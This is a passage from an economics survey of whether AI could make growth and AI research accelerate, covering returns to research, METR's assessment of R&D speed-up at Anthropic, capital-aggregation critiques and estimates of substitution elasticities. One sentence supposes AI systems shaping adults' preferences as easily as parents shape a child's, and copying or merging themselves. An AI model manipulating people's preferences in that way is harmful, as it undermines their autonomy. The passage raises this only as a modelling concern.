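Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, research consists of tasks that are gross complements, like the production tasks in earlier sections, and AI can progress in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks.

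Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough for research to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit research. Improving capability alone also leaves the total amount of research work limited, because the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return, which is the number of times efficiency or capability doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Acceleration continues only if both returns are above one.

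For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, both in logarithmic units per year, to get a return of 1.07. The calculation for capability starts from the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Combining these figures with the distribution of task lengths gives a return of 3.45, which means that each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research about 11-fold.

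The capability estimate assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, the estimate would be about 1.9. Even at zero, where tasks are needed in fixed proportions, it would be about 1.35. So human bottlenecks are less likely than the pace of efficiency gains to stop acceleration.

Tadepalli varies the inputs over plausible ranges and finds that both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations, but says this figure is not a probability. Acceleration continues in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

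The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need to train models and run experiments, and including it could reverse the result. Farboodi and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Suppose computing power for experiments has grown at the same rate and matters as much to research as staff do. Past efficiency gains then came from a much larger increase in inputs, and the return falls from 1.07 to about 0.8. If experiments then stop growing because the number of chips is fixed, AI labour contributes only half of what an increase in both inputs would, and the return is about 0.4. The estimate is therefore more convincing if the world keeps building chips than if the stock is fixed, as in Tadepalli's model.

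### The case that research has diminishing returns

Everyone in this debate accepts that ideas get harder to find, and β already accounts for this. The finding by Bloom and his co-authors supplied the estimate of one third, so it is not an objection to the condition. When machines can do nearly all work, the returns to research would have to become much worse than they have been to prevent acceleration.

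FAI predicts this, with the return on research tending to zero unless there is a major breakthrough. The essay compares the situation to countries that admit large numbers of guest workers, whose marginal product becomes very low. That comparison shows diminishing returns to one kind of labour, which λ and α already allow for, and it gives little reason to expect λ/β to fall. A better reason for doubt is that estimates from a period of slow growth may not apply to an economy with thousands of times as much research. Trammell and Korinek note that if the stock of technologies to discover is finite, β must eventually rise without limit and progress must stop.

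Another possibility is that research has to happen in sequence. If every advance depends on the result of the last experiment, and each experiment takes a month, even a billion researchers can make only twelve advances a year. In that case λ falls towards zero as research effort grows, and automation can bring the growth rate closer to a ceiling but not above it. Better technology might shorten the experiments and raise the ceiling, though Trammell and Korinek consider it speculative whether this would be enough. They also expect AI systems to lose less from working in parallel than people do, since one large system can share information better than many separate brains.

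Research may also need information from outside the laboratory. If engineers can learn which designs work only by seeing them in use, the growth of the wider economy limits research, however many virtual researchers there are. This would slow the feedback but not necessarily stop it, because a growing economy also produces more information.

The rising cost of checking ideas, which can halt growth in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, could also become the bottleneck. If people have to do a tenth of research tasks, all of them checking, and σ is 0.5, the ceiling formula from the task model still allows research output to rise a hundredfold. If the share that needs people grows to a fifth, the ceiling falls to 25 times the starting level. If machines can do the checking, it is one more research cost, and acceleration depends on whether the machines' productivity rises faster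 than the cost of checking.

Firms may also lack a reason to innovate faster. A firm that develops a better product profits from it only until a competitor develops an even better one. As innovation speeds up, this period gets shorter, so investment in research can stall even when the technology would permit faster growth. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research slows growth. This obstacle depends on how the economy rewards research, so governments could respond with subsidies or prizes.

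### What METR's estimate shows about λ and β

The best direct evidence that AI speeds up research comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

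According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

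This is good evidence that AI labour can speed up research, and so that λ is above zero when machines do much of the work. To estimate λ, we also need to know how much research labour has increased. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers very roughly a tenfold increase. If software progress alone doubles the overall pace, software must be improving more than twice as fast, because overall progress also depends on training compute. Cotra allows for a two- to threefold speed-up in software and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Labour must then have sped up by the square of that, four- to ninefold, and by more now that the easier improvements are gone.

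This calculation cannot be used to measure λ, the exponent on labour, because it assumes that λ is one half. Anthropic employees informally report an uplift of about 12 times, a figure that is more independent of that assumption. If they are right and software is improving two to three times as fast, λ is between about 0.28 and 0.44. Allowing for ideas that became harder to find during the year would make it somewhat higher. This range is only a rough guide, though, because people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

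METR's estimate is even weaker evidence about β. An increase in research labour raises the pace of progress at once, whatever β is. β matters later, when progress gradually slows unless research labour keeps growing. So a doubling over one year could be the start of sustained acceleration or a temporary jump that ends when AI stops taking over new research tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's finding that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, that finding covers only the next year. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

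A new method can double the pace of progress even without any feedback from AI to research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress on three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, whose scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. The arrival of reasoning models is unlikely to explain all of the later speed-up at Anthropic, though, because METR's comparison period already includes early ones.

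To estimate β, METR would need several years of data on research labour, experiments and progress, including periods when AI's contribution to research was not rising. The estimate would still apply only to AI research, while the condition for the whole economy also depends on how hard it is to find better medicines, materials and machines.

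## The view that these models cannot answer the question

The four views so far rely on the same kind of equation but disagree about what to put into it. Other critics doubt the equation itself. They say a function fitted to an economy run by people is a poor guide to one run by machines, and some add that "capital" was never a quantity that could go into a function.

### Adding up unlike machines

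In practice, statisticians measure K in money, because robots, warehouses and data centres have no physical unit in common. The measure therefore depends on prices. If an economy doubles its stock of chips while the price of a chip halves, the money value of the chips doesn't change, although they can do twice as much computing. Statisticians correct for price changes like this, but the weights they give each kind of machine in the correction also come from prices.

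In a 1953 article, the economist Joan Robinson called the production function "a powerful instrument of miseducation" (quoted in Cohen and Harcourt, *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?*). The article started the Cambridge capital controversy, a long dispute between economists in Cambridge, England, and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The English side's best argument was reswitching, in which firms drop a production method as interest rates fall and return to it as they fall further. Suppose there are two ways to make a bottle of champagne. One takes 7 hours of work two periods before the sale. The other takes 2 hours three periods before and 6 hours one period before. Firms pay interest on wages from the date of the work, so at an interest rate of r per period a bottle costs, in hours' wages,

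7(1 + r)² by the first method and 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r) by the second.

The two costs are equal when r is 50% or 100%. If a period is ten years, these rates are about 4% and 7% a year. The second method is cheaper at rates between these two, and the first is cheaper at any lower or higher rate.

If the interest rate falls from just above 100% to just below it, firms switch from a method that takes 7 hours a bottle to one that takes 8, so output per worker falls. In a production function f(k) with diminishing returns, a lower return on capital always goes with more capital and more output per worker, so no such function can describe this economy. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Economics in a Different Key*, Paul Samuelson, a leading economist on the American side, conceded that reswitching was logically possible.

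Even if each firm can measure its own capital, the capital of different firms may not add up to a single K. Franklin Fisher worked out when it does, assuming that workers can move between firms but machines can't. With constant returns, the firms' technologies must be identical except for a multiplier on capital. Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read* quotes the economist Kevin Bryan, who calls the conditions for aggregation "ridiculously stringent".

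A partly automated economy fails Fisher's condition. Suppose each robot is one unit of capital and produces 0.5 units of output by itself, while 100 workers with E units of equipment produce √(100E). An economy with 200 units of capital then produces 150 if half of it is robots, about 141 if all of it is equipment, and 100 if all of it is robots. But if owners can choose what to build, they build 100 units of equipment before any robots, so output again depends only on total capital. The problem is therefore most serious during a transition, when the economy still has many machines designed for human workers.

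Felipe and McCombie argue in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change* that the fit between production functions and the data, which economists often cite to defend these functions, is a tautology. The value of output equals wages plus profits by definition, and when their shares are steady, this identity looks like a Cobb-Douglas function whatever the technology. In *Aggregation in Production Functions*, Felipe and Fisher (2003) reject all the standard defences.

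Baqaee and Farhi (2018), in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, accept the English side's criticism and define the aggregate production function without a total for capital. They treat each kind of machine and worker as a separate input, and define the function as the most output an economy can produce from given amounts of these inputs. But the function exists only if people divide their spending in the same proportions at every income and the market has no distortions, such as monopoly pricing.

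AI could easily violate both conditions. The first fails in Trammell's example, where people stop wanting more machine-made goods and spend a growing share of their income on human services. That economy has no single measure of output, so whether F_K falls depends on the prices used to add up the goods.

### Dividing inputs differently

Other critics object to the division between capital and labour. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that economists are trained to picture AI as a tool, like an injection-moulding machine, when an AI system that could found a company and learn new skills would be more like a worker. The essay concludes that such AI could have no equilibrium price, because new workers open up new opportunities, so demand for them would keep growing, while experience in making AI would keep lowering its cost. In growth theory's terms, the marginal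 product of AI doesn't fall and its cost does. Both are assumptions about returns, so the argument needs the same evidence as the models it criticizes.

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, replace the two categories altogether. Hardware, X, performs physical actions, and software, S, provides the instructions:

Y = F(X, S), where
X = physical labour + physical capital, including computers, and
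S = human mental work + digital software.

People and machines are substitutes within hardware and within software. Hardware and software are gross complements, because lifting a load takes both a crane and instructions for operating it. Output per unit of hardware therefore has a maximum, however good the software is.

Let Y = 0.8XS/(X + S), a CES function with σ = 0.5, and keep the 25% saving rate and 5% depreciation rate from the earlier examples. In an industrial economy, machines supply the hardware and people supply the software. If people supply one unit of software, F_K falls from 0.2 with one unit of capital to 0.008 with nine, and the economy stops growing when capital reaches three units.

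Under full automation, AI software can run on every available computer, so software grows along with capital. If each unit of capital comes with one unit of software, this is an AK economy in which output is 0.4 per unit of capital at any scale and capital grows by 5% a year forever. But if some essential mental work always needs a person, human work and digital software become gross complements, and returns diminish as in the task model. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes the same distinction within the same framework.

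The framework's conclusion about research contradicts the previous section. Better software raises growth in the automated economy to 13% when each unit of capital comes with nine units of software, but growth can never exceed 15%. Ideas cannot make growth accelerate without end because Growiec and colleagues assume that ideas improve only software. They count a better machine as more hardware, and argue that the laws of thermodynamics limit energy efficiency. But research can also make hardware cheaper to build. As long as it does, the same saving buys more hardware each year and growth can still accelerate.

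Growiec and colleagues expect an automated economy to grow as fast as computing power has, which they put at 20–30% a year. But computing was a small part of the economy when it grew that fast. Once computers make up most of the capital stock, total saving limits how much people can spend on adding more. If people save 25% of output and hardware doesn't get cheaper, 20% growth would require annual output equal to the value of the entire capital stock.

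They also calibrate the model to American data for 1968–2019 and find σ = 0.83 between hardware and software but only 0.36 between human mental work and digital software, so people were still a bottleneck in that period. They base their prediction of full automation on their expectations about AI, not on these data.

### Counting AI as labour

*Taking AGI Literally*, an undated draft by the economist Tom Cunningham, keeps the standard model and counts AI as labour. Cunningham defines AGI as AI that can do every task that any person can do, including physical tasks through robots. He imagines that the United States has 100 million AGIs, each equal to one worker, and that their number doubles every year. Output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function with an exponent of two thirds on labour.

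Cunningham writes that doubling the workforce would raise output by a third, but this function gives 59%. Growth would be slower at first, while people still made up much of the workforce. With 165 million human workers, doubling the number of AGIs for the first time would raise output by about 24% if capital stayed the same. Capital would then grow because there would be more output to save, and technology would improve faster because there would be more researchers. Cunningham concludes that output would soon double roughly every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

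Slow adoption would delay this but not prevent it. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but each year the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output, a rate that would take about 20 years to halve a fixed gap. Actual output still nearly triples in five years and grows by about 85% in the seventh year.

Cunningham answers the argument about human bottlenecks by saying that, by definition, AGI hasn't arrived if some task still needs people. He therefore reads forecasts of modest growth as forecasts that AGI is decades away. He thinks we should give up the expectation that life with AGI would be roughly normal. He cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts considered a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They expected this to add only 1.5% to GDP growth over 2025–2050, compared with a scenario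 of slow AI progress.

The weak point of the argument is that it assumes the number of AGIs doubles without anyone having to pay for them. If people have to buy them out of savings, the model becomes much like Erdil and Besiroglu's, in which owners accumulate AI. With the usual rates of saving and depreciation and no new technology, their formula gives a yearly doubling only if an AI worker costs a few thousand dollars, well below their estimate of $15,000. So the cost of one more AI worker matters much more than whether economists call AI capital or labour.

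### Assumptions about who owns, consumes and decides

Some critics think relabelling the inputs doesn't go far enough. They describe economic reasoning as projecting an extremely complicated world onto perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Choosing the projection is harder than solving the equations. Economists have chosen projections that suit human economies, and these rest on assumptions so basic that papers seldom state them.

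One such assumption is that only people consume. Another is that people's preferences are fairly stable, although AI systems might shape adults' preferences as easily as parents shape those of a five-year-old. Models also take property rights as given, but in practice these rights depend on who holds power. Finally, models treat market participants as separate individuals, although AI systems might copy themselves or merge.

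The theory of comparative advantage implies that people will always have something to sell, but not that they will earn enough to live on. The argument is that an AI system busy with one job can't do another. But if the system's owner can start a second copy, the relevant cost is the cost of that copy, and people might find work only at wages far below what they need.

These critics accept a broad analysis that covers every important consideration, even in politics or military technology, and a narrow one that states clearly where it applies. They object to narrow models presented as broad forecasts. Suppose an analysis ignores ten issues, each of which could reverse its conclusion, and the usual assumption about each has a 60% chance of being right. The conclusion then holds in only 0.6% of cases.

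That calculation assumes that the issues are independent and that all ten could reverse the same conclusion. Many of them have more effect on who benefits from growth than on returns to capital, since a data centre does the same amount of computing whoever owns it. If only three could reverse a conclusion about returns, the figure would be 22%. Ownership can still affect whether growth continues, because AI systems that owned capital might save nearly all their income, while people who feared losing their property might build less.

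### Simplifications that stop being harmless

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how far to trust growth models outside past experience. Matt Clancy, an economist, says that modellers choose simplifications that make little difference in the setting they study but may matter a great deal elsewhere.

The choice of σ shows how. The table compares two CES functions with different values of σ. Both put a weight of one third on capital and give one unit of output per worker when capital per worker is one.

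| Capital per worker | Output per worker, σ = 0.9 | Output per worker, σ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 15 | about 800 |

When capital per worker doubles, an economist could hardly tell the two economies apart, and rounding σ to one would do no harm. But when capital per worker grows a millionfold, one economy produces more than 50 times as much as the other.

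Clancy thinks the models suggest that advanced AI would speed up growth but can't support strong quantitative forecasts. Rinehart (2024) goes further in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, arguing that explosive growth "breaks the models" and would require AI to spread without friction. Neither point rules out explosive growth, because growth could be very fast for decades before the models break, and Cunningham's example shows that it can be rapid even when adoption is slow.

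Besiroglu replies that growth accelerated after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so a forecast of no acceleration needs defending too. Any such forecast contains an assumption about returns, even if it has no equations. For example, someone who expects AI capital to grow by 30% a year and add half a percentage point to output growth is assuming that 1% more AI capital raises output by less than 0.02%.

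Formal models make such assumptions easier to find and change. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, users can set how strongly AI and human work complement each other, how research pays off, how costly it is to add capital quickly and how efficient hardware can become. Baqaee and Farhi say the production function survived partly because its critics had no workable replacement, citing the adage that "you need a model to beat a model".

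A more detailed model doesn't necessarily have a more realistic assumption about returns. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates individual households and tracks payments among them, firms, the government and foreign owners. But output still comes from a CES function, so output has a ceiling as capital grows if the inputs are gross complements.

### Which conclusions survive a change of framework

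The human bottleneck doesn't depend on how economists define capital. If everything people want requires some minimum amount of human work, and the supply of that work is fixed, output has a ceiling however one values the machines. The hardware-software framework gives the same result. Cunningham accepts it but calls such an economy pre-AGI.

The case for constant returns under full automation can also be made without a total for K. Suppose a collection of robots, chip factories and power stations can build an identical collection, replace whatever wears out and have some output left over. The economy can then grow by copying the whole collection, as long as it doesn't run out of anything it can't make. Economists can test whether that is possible with input-output models, which track each material and product separately. Reswitching doesn't undermine this argument, because the copies use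 the same methods as the original.

The claim that research makes growth accelerate is less certain. It is true if ideas keep making hardware cheaper or more productive, but not if they improve only software and software needs hardware to have any effect. Predictions of specific growth rates are even less certain, because they also depend on how well machines replace people when there is far more capital than economists have ever observed.

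## Evidence on how easily capital replaces labour

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) are below one. If σ stayed below one no matter how much capital people built, returns to capital would diminish towards zero. But these estimates are based on machines that mostly needed people to run them, so the dispute about AI is mainly about whether σ will stay that low. Trammell and Korinek, for example, accept that σ is at most one today and ask whether AI will raise it.

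### How economists estimate σ

In a CES economy with competitive markets,

change in ln(K/L) = σ × change in ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × change in ln(A_K/A_L),

where w is the wage, r is the yearly cost of renting a unit of capital, and A_K and A_L are the productivities of capital and labour. The obvious method is to compare capital per worker with w/r. The difficulty is the last term, because nobody observes A_K and A_L directly.

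If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, and workers become 10% more productive relative to machines, the wage change adds 10σ percent to capital per worker and the productivity change adds 10(1 − σ) percent. The total is 10% whatever σ is. Rich economies have grown roughly like this for most of their modern history, so that history is consistent with almost any σ. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, cite a 1978 proof by Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez that data over time on output, inputs and marginal products can never identify σ by themselves. To estimate it, economists need wages or capital costs to differ for reasons unrelated to technology.

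### Estimates from 0.3 to 1.25

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collects 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, which makes Cobb-Douglas look like a reasonable approximation. About a fifth of the estimates are above one.

They attribute much of that 0.9 to publication bias. A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who gets one will probably try another method, but one who gets 2 by chance has no obvious reason to. Journals therefore publish overestimates without the underestimates that would balance them. If this is happening, less precise estimates should be larger on average, and they are. An estimate with a standard error 0.1 larger is about 0.09 higher on average. Extrapolating to a perfectly precise estimate gives about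 0.5, and four other corrections give between 0.43 and 0.55.

Their preferred figure is lower still, at 0.3, with a 95% upper bound of 0.6. It depends on two judgements, that comparing industries is better than comparing countries and that studies should use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. The second is debatable because economists measure the cost of capital poorly, and random errors in it push a simple estimate of σ towards zero. So 0.3 may be too low, though the error would have to be large for the true value to be above one.

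Oberfield and Raval reach a similar answer by another route. They compared American factories in places with high and low wages, relying on influences such as pleasant weather, which affects how many people want to live somewhere but not how a factory works. Within a factory, σ is roughly 0.3 to 0.5. But a whole sector can replace labour with capital even if no factory does, because higher wages help factories that use little labour to take customers from those that use a lot. In the simplest version of their model,

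σ for the sector = (1 − χ) × σ within factories + χ × ε.

Here ε measures how readily customers switch between factories' products when prices change, and χ measures, on a scale from zero to one, how much the factories differ in their use of capital. A fuller version gives an estimate for σ of 0.5 to 0.7 in American manufacturing, slightly lower in 2007 than in 1972. Including new technology that firms adopt in response to wages would raise the estimate, but not above one.

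The formula also suggests that AI could raise σ for a sector even if no firm gets better at replacing its own workers. Suppose σ within firms is 0.4 and ε is 4. The sector's σ is then 0.58 when χ is 0.05, and it reaches one when χ is about 0.17. In a sector split between firms with no workers and firms with no machines, χ is one and the sector's σ is 4. Highly automated newcomers could therefore raise an industry's σ above one by competing with conventional firms. The effect on the whole economy would be weaker, since people switch between two delivery companies more easily than between deliveries and nursing.

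The best-known estimate of σ above one comes from Karabarbounis and Neiman's *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2013). Using data on 59 countries from 1975 to 2012, they found that labour's share of corporate income fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide while investment goods became 25% cheaper relative to consumption goods. Labour's share fell more in countries where the relative price of investment goods fell faster, which implies that σ is about 1.25. At that value, cheaper investment goods would explain about half of the global fall in labour's share.

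Gechert and colleagues trust this kind of cross-country comparison least. Glover and Short (2019) estimate a σ near or below one and conclude that growth in capital per worker cannot explain the fall. Even a σ of 1.25 would be too low for endless growth in the CES example from the first section, where it gave F_K a floor of only about 0.01.

### Software and AI

A single σ for all capital can hide large differences between kinds of capital. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Aum and Shin (2024) used data on Korean firms and found σ of 0.6 between equipment and labour but 1.6 between software and labour. They attributed two thirds of the fall in Korea's labour share from 1990 to 2018 to software.

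The difference could matter a great deal for growth. Suppose software and people together form one input, which works with equipment. If σ between software and people stayed at 1.6 at every scale, the economy could produce output without any people and could escape diminishing returns by accumulating software and equipment together. This could happen even if the average σ for all capital were below one.

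A second paper titled *Is Software Eating the World?*, by Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. They used industry data from the United States and 11 European countries up to 2019, and found σ of 0.54 between capital and labour and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. In their simulations, cheaper computing raises labour's share, because firms buy more computing but spend a smaller fraction of their costs on it.

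Aum and Shin compare software with labour inside firms, while Bontadini and colleagues compare software with all the other inputs an industry uses and leave out the software industry. Bontadini and colleagues warn that their estimates may be too low because national accounts treat cloud service payments as everyday expenses instead of capital. Neither dataset covers the AI systems that appeared after 2022.

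Most evidence on AI concerns particular kinds of work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20–50% on online freelance platforms. American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13%, while effects in Denmark were below 1%.

Such figures show that AI can replace people in a task, but σ for an economy also depends on how easily one task can replace another. Bontadini and colleagues point out that when firms assign each task entirely to people or entirely to machines, σ between capital and labour equals σ between tasks, as long as the set of automated tasks doesn't change.

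### Computing power and researchers in AI laboratories

The same question arises inside the companies that build AI. If AI systems replace researchers but the number of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, given here in the notation of the section on research. If σ between computing power and researchers is above one, acceleration requires λ > β. If σ is below one, acceleration requires a negative β, which means that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

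One study estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One method gives 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The other gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that adding more of either helps little without more of the other.

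The two methods use the same data, but the first measures the input as units of computing power and the second as the number of experiments near the scale of the largest current models. The second method assumes that testing an idea for a bigger model takes a bigger experiment.

A hypothetical example shows how this reverses the answer. Suppose wages double, the price of computing halves, and computing power per researcher rises 36-fold. Computing is then four times cheaper relative to wages, and labs have responded by using 36 times as much per researcher, which gives a σ of about 2.6. Now suppose the largest models also need 36 times as much computing power. A full-scale experiment then costs 18 times as much as before, or nine times as much relative to wages, yet labs still run the same number per researcher. They haven't replaced expensive experiments with cheaper researchers, so σ is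 zero.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments at each lab never changed, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing costs differently.

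The disagreement is about how much labs can learn from small experiments. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale give reliable results, a lab can run a thousand times as many. This fixed advantage doesn't change the long-run condition, but if AI systems keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests, the same chips will support more and more useful experiments. Acceleration might then continue even if σ between experiments and researchers is close to zero.

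*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) lists how labs divide their research spending among people, data and computing as one of the biggest unknowns. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper tentatively gives a rough estimate of 9% since the launch of coding agents. That figure has been rising, but a shortage of experiments could make it fall again.

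### Why estimates of σ cannot settle the limit

All these estimates describe how firms respond to modest price changes, using the technology of their time. The Inada condition concerns what happens to F_K as capital grows without limit. Two economies could therefore produce the same estimates even if F_K falls towards zero in one but not in the other.

Let k be capital per worker and y be output per worker. In the first economy,

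y = 2k/(1 + k),

which is a CES function with σ = 0.5. The second economy has the same function until k reaches 2, and after that

y = (8 + 2k)/9.

People in the second economy know how to build machines that work without people, each producing 2/9 of a unit of output a year. At first, an extra unit of ordinary capital produces more than that, so nobody builds the machines. When k reaches 2, the marginal product of ordinary capital falls to 2/9, and all further capital goes into the new machines.

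| Capital per worker | Output, first economy | Output, second economy | F_K, first economy | F_K, second economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.11 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 223 | almost 0 | 0.22 |

An economist with perfect data from when k was below 2 would estimate σ at 0.5 in both economies. But with the usual saving rate of 25% and depreciation rate of 5%, the first economy stops growing when k reaches 9, while the second grows forever, at a rate that approaches about 0.6% a year.

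This is the switch to robots described in the section on full automation, but starting from a σ well below one. The answer therefore depends on whether people can build such machines and how much the machines would produce. The argument doesn't make them any more likely, and past estimates of σ contain almost no information about either question.

### How much work machines can do

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides more direct evidence. It measures how often AI agents do freelance projects that clients had paid people to do at least as well as a professional. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects at launch, and newer models have scored much higher.

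If the best score rose from 2.5% to 40% in two years, the share of projects that no agent could do would shrink by more than a fifth each year. By Jones and Tonetti's reconstruction, machines took over only 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in American business each year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the historical one measures what firms actually automated across the economy, and a firm may take years to adopt something that already works. But if the rest of the economy automated at even a quarter of the hypothetical pace, the human share of tasks would shrink about three times as fast as it has in the past.

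The index covers unusually convenient projects, each with a written brief and a finished product that someone can judge. It leaves out physical work and remote work that involves dealing with clients or colleagues along the way, such as tutoring or managing a team. But the index can also understate how much labour AI saves, because an agent that does nine tenths of a project well and spoils the rest gets no credit.

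Machines have made slower progress with physical work. Driverless cars are among the most advanced examples. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in several American cities and have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they still need help in unusual situations. Because driving is a single occupation with well-mapped surroundings, progress in it gives little indication of when robots will be able to do other physical work, such as rewiring an old house.

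Automation is therefore improving rapidly for one group of tasks and much more slowly for another. As long as the second group remains essential, its unautomated tasks will still limit output, however high scores on the Remote Labor Index rise.

### The fall in labour's share of income

Some people take the fall in labour's share of income as a sign that capital already replaces labour more easily than it used to. The share of American gross domestic income that goes to employees' pay and benefits has fallen over several decades to about half. This measure is not directly comparable with the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. Oberfield and Raval put the fall in labour's share at 8 percentage points across the American economy and more than 15 in manufacturing.

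The decline began long before modern AI, and most explanations for it don't require σ to be above one. Explanations based on growth in capital per worker or cheaper investment goods do, but Gechert and colleagues list several that don't, including automation, offshoring, the growing dominance of large firms, slower productivity growth and demographic change.

Oberfield and Raval used their estimate of σ to separate these causes in manufacturing. Technology that favoured capital over labour reduced labour's share by 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, with a faster decline after 2000. Labour also became more expensive relative to capital, which raised its share because σ was below one, but too little to offset the change in technology. Labour's share can therefore fall even if σ stays between 0.5 and 0.7.

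### What would show σ passing one

Bontadini and colleagues give a relation that could serve as a test. With competitive markets and no change in which tasks machines can do,

ln(capital's share/labour's share) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(w/r).

Suppose capital earns 40% of income and its cost relative to wages then halves. Its share falls to 32% if σ is 0.5 and rises to 49% if σ is 1.5. The distinctive pattern for a σ above one is therefore that capital's share rises even though wages rise and the return on capital falls.

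| What changes | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capital, σ below one | rises | falls | falls |
| More capital, σ above one | rises | falls | rises |
| More capital, perfect substitutes | stays the same | stays the same | rises |
| Machines take over new tasks | may rise or fall | rises at first | rises |
| Firms charge more above their costs | falls | reported profits rise, but an extra machine earns no more | rises, if it includes profits |

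In practice, several of these changes happen together. Automation raises capital's share of income, and the investment that follows raises wages and lowers the return on capital, so the combined effect can look just like that of a σ above one. The American data are ambiguous for a similar reason. Bontadini and colleagues find that software's share of income has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the industry that produces software, where the rise may reflect the success of a few firms.

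A clearer test would need the price of AI to change while its abilities stay the same, as after a chip shortage or a new tax. If the price rose and firms then spent a smaller share of their costs on AI and a larger share on people, σ between the two would be above one. A floor on F_K is harder to detect, because the return on AI capital would have to level off while the amount of that capital keeps multiplying. Economists would also have to check that new inventions were not keeping the return up, and that the return was high enough for the part people save to cover depreciation.

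## Evidence on whether AI capital costs more or less as it grows

The argument for a ceiling on AI capital depends on the average running cost of that capital, V/K in Stiefenhofer's model, rising without limit. In 2026, memory chips roughly tripled in price, rents rose even for four-year-old AI chips, and the price of generating capacity in the largest American electricity market hit its legal maximum. These increases are consistent with the argument but don't establish it, because prices rise in any building boom, whether or not there is a limit to how much the world can eventually build.

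### Three kinds of rising cost

The claim that AI capital gets more expensive as it grows may mean any of three things. The supply curve may slope upward at a given date, so that buyers who want twice as many chips this year pay more for each. There may be an adjustment cost, so that doubling the stock in one year costs more than doubling it over ten. Or the long-run cost may be superlinear, so that maintaining twice as much AI capital costs more than twice as much, even after suppliers have had decades to adjust.

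The AK economy from the section on full automation shows why the difference matters. If each machine always costs one unit of output and makes 0.4 units a year, the economy grows by 5% a year with the usual 25% saving and 5% depreciation.

Now suppose the price of a machine depends on how fast people build:

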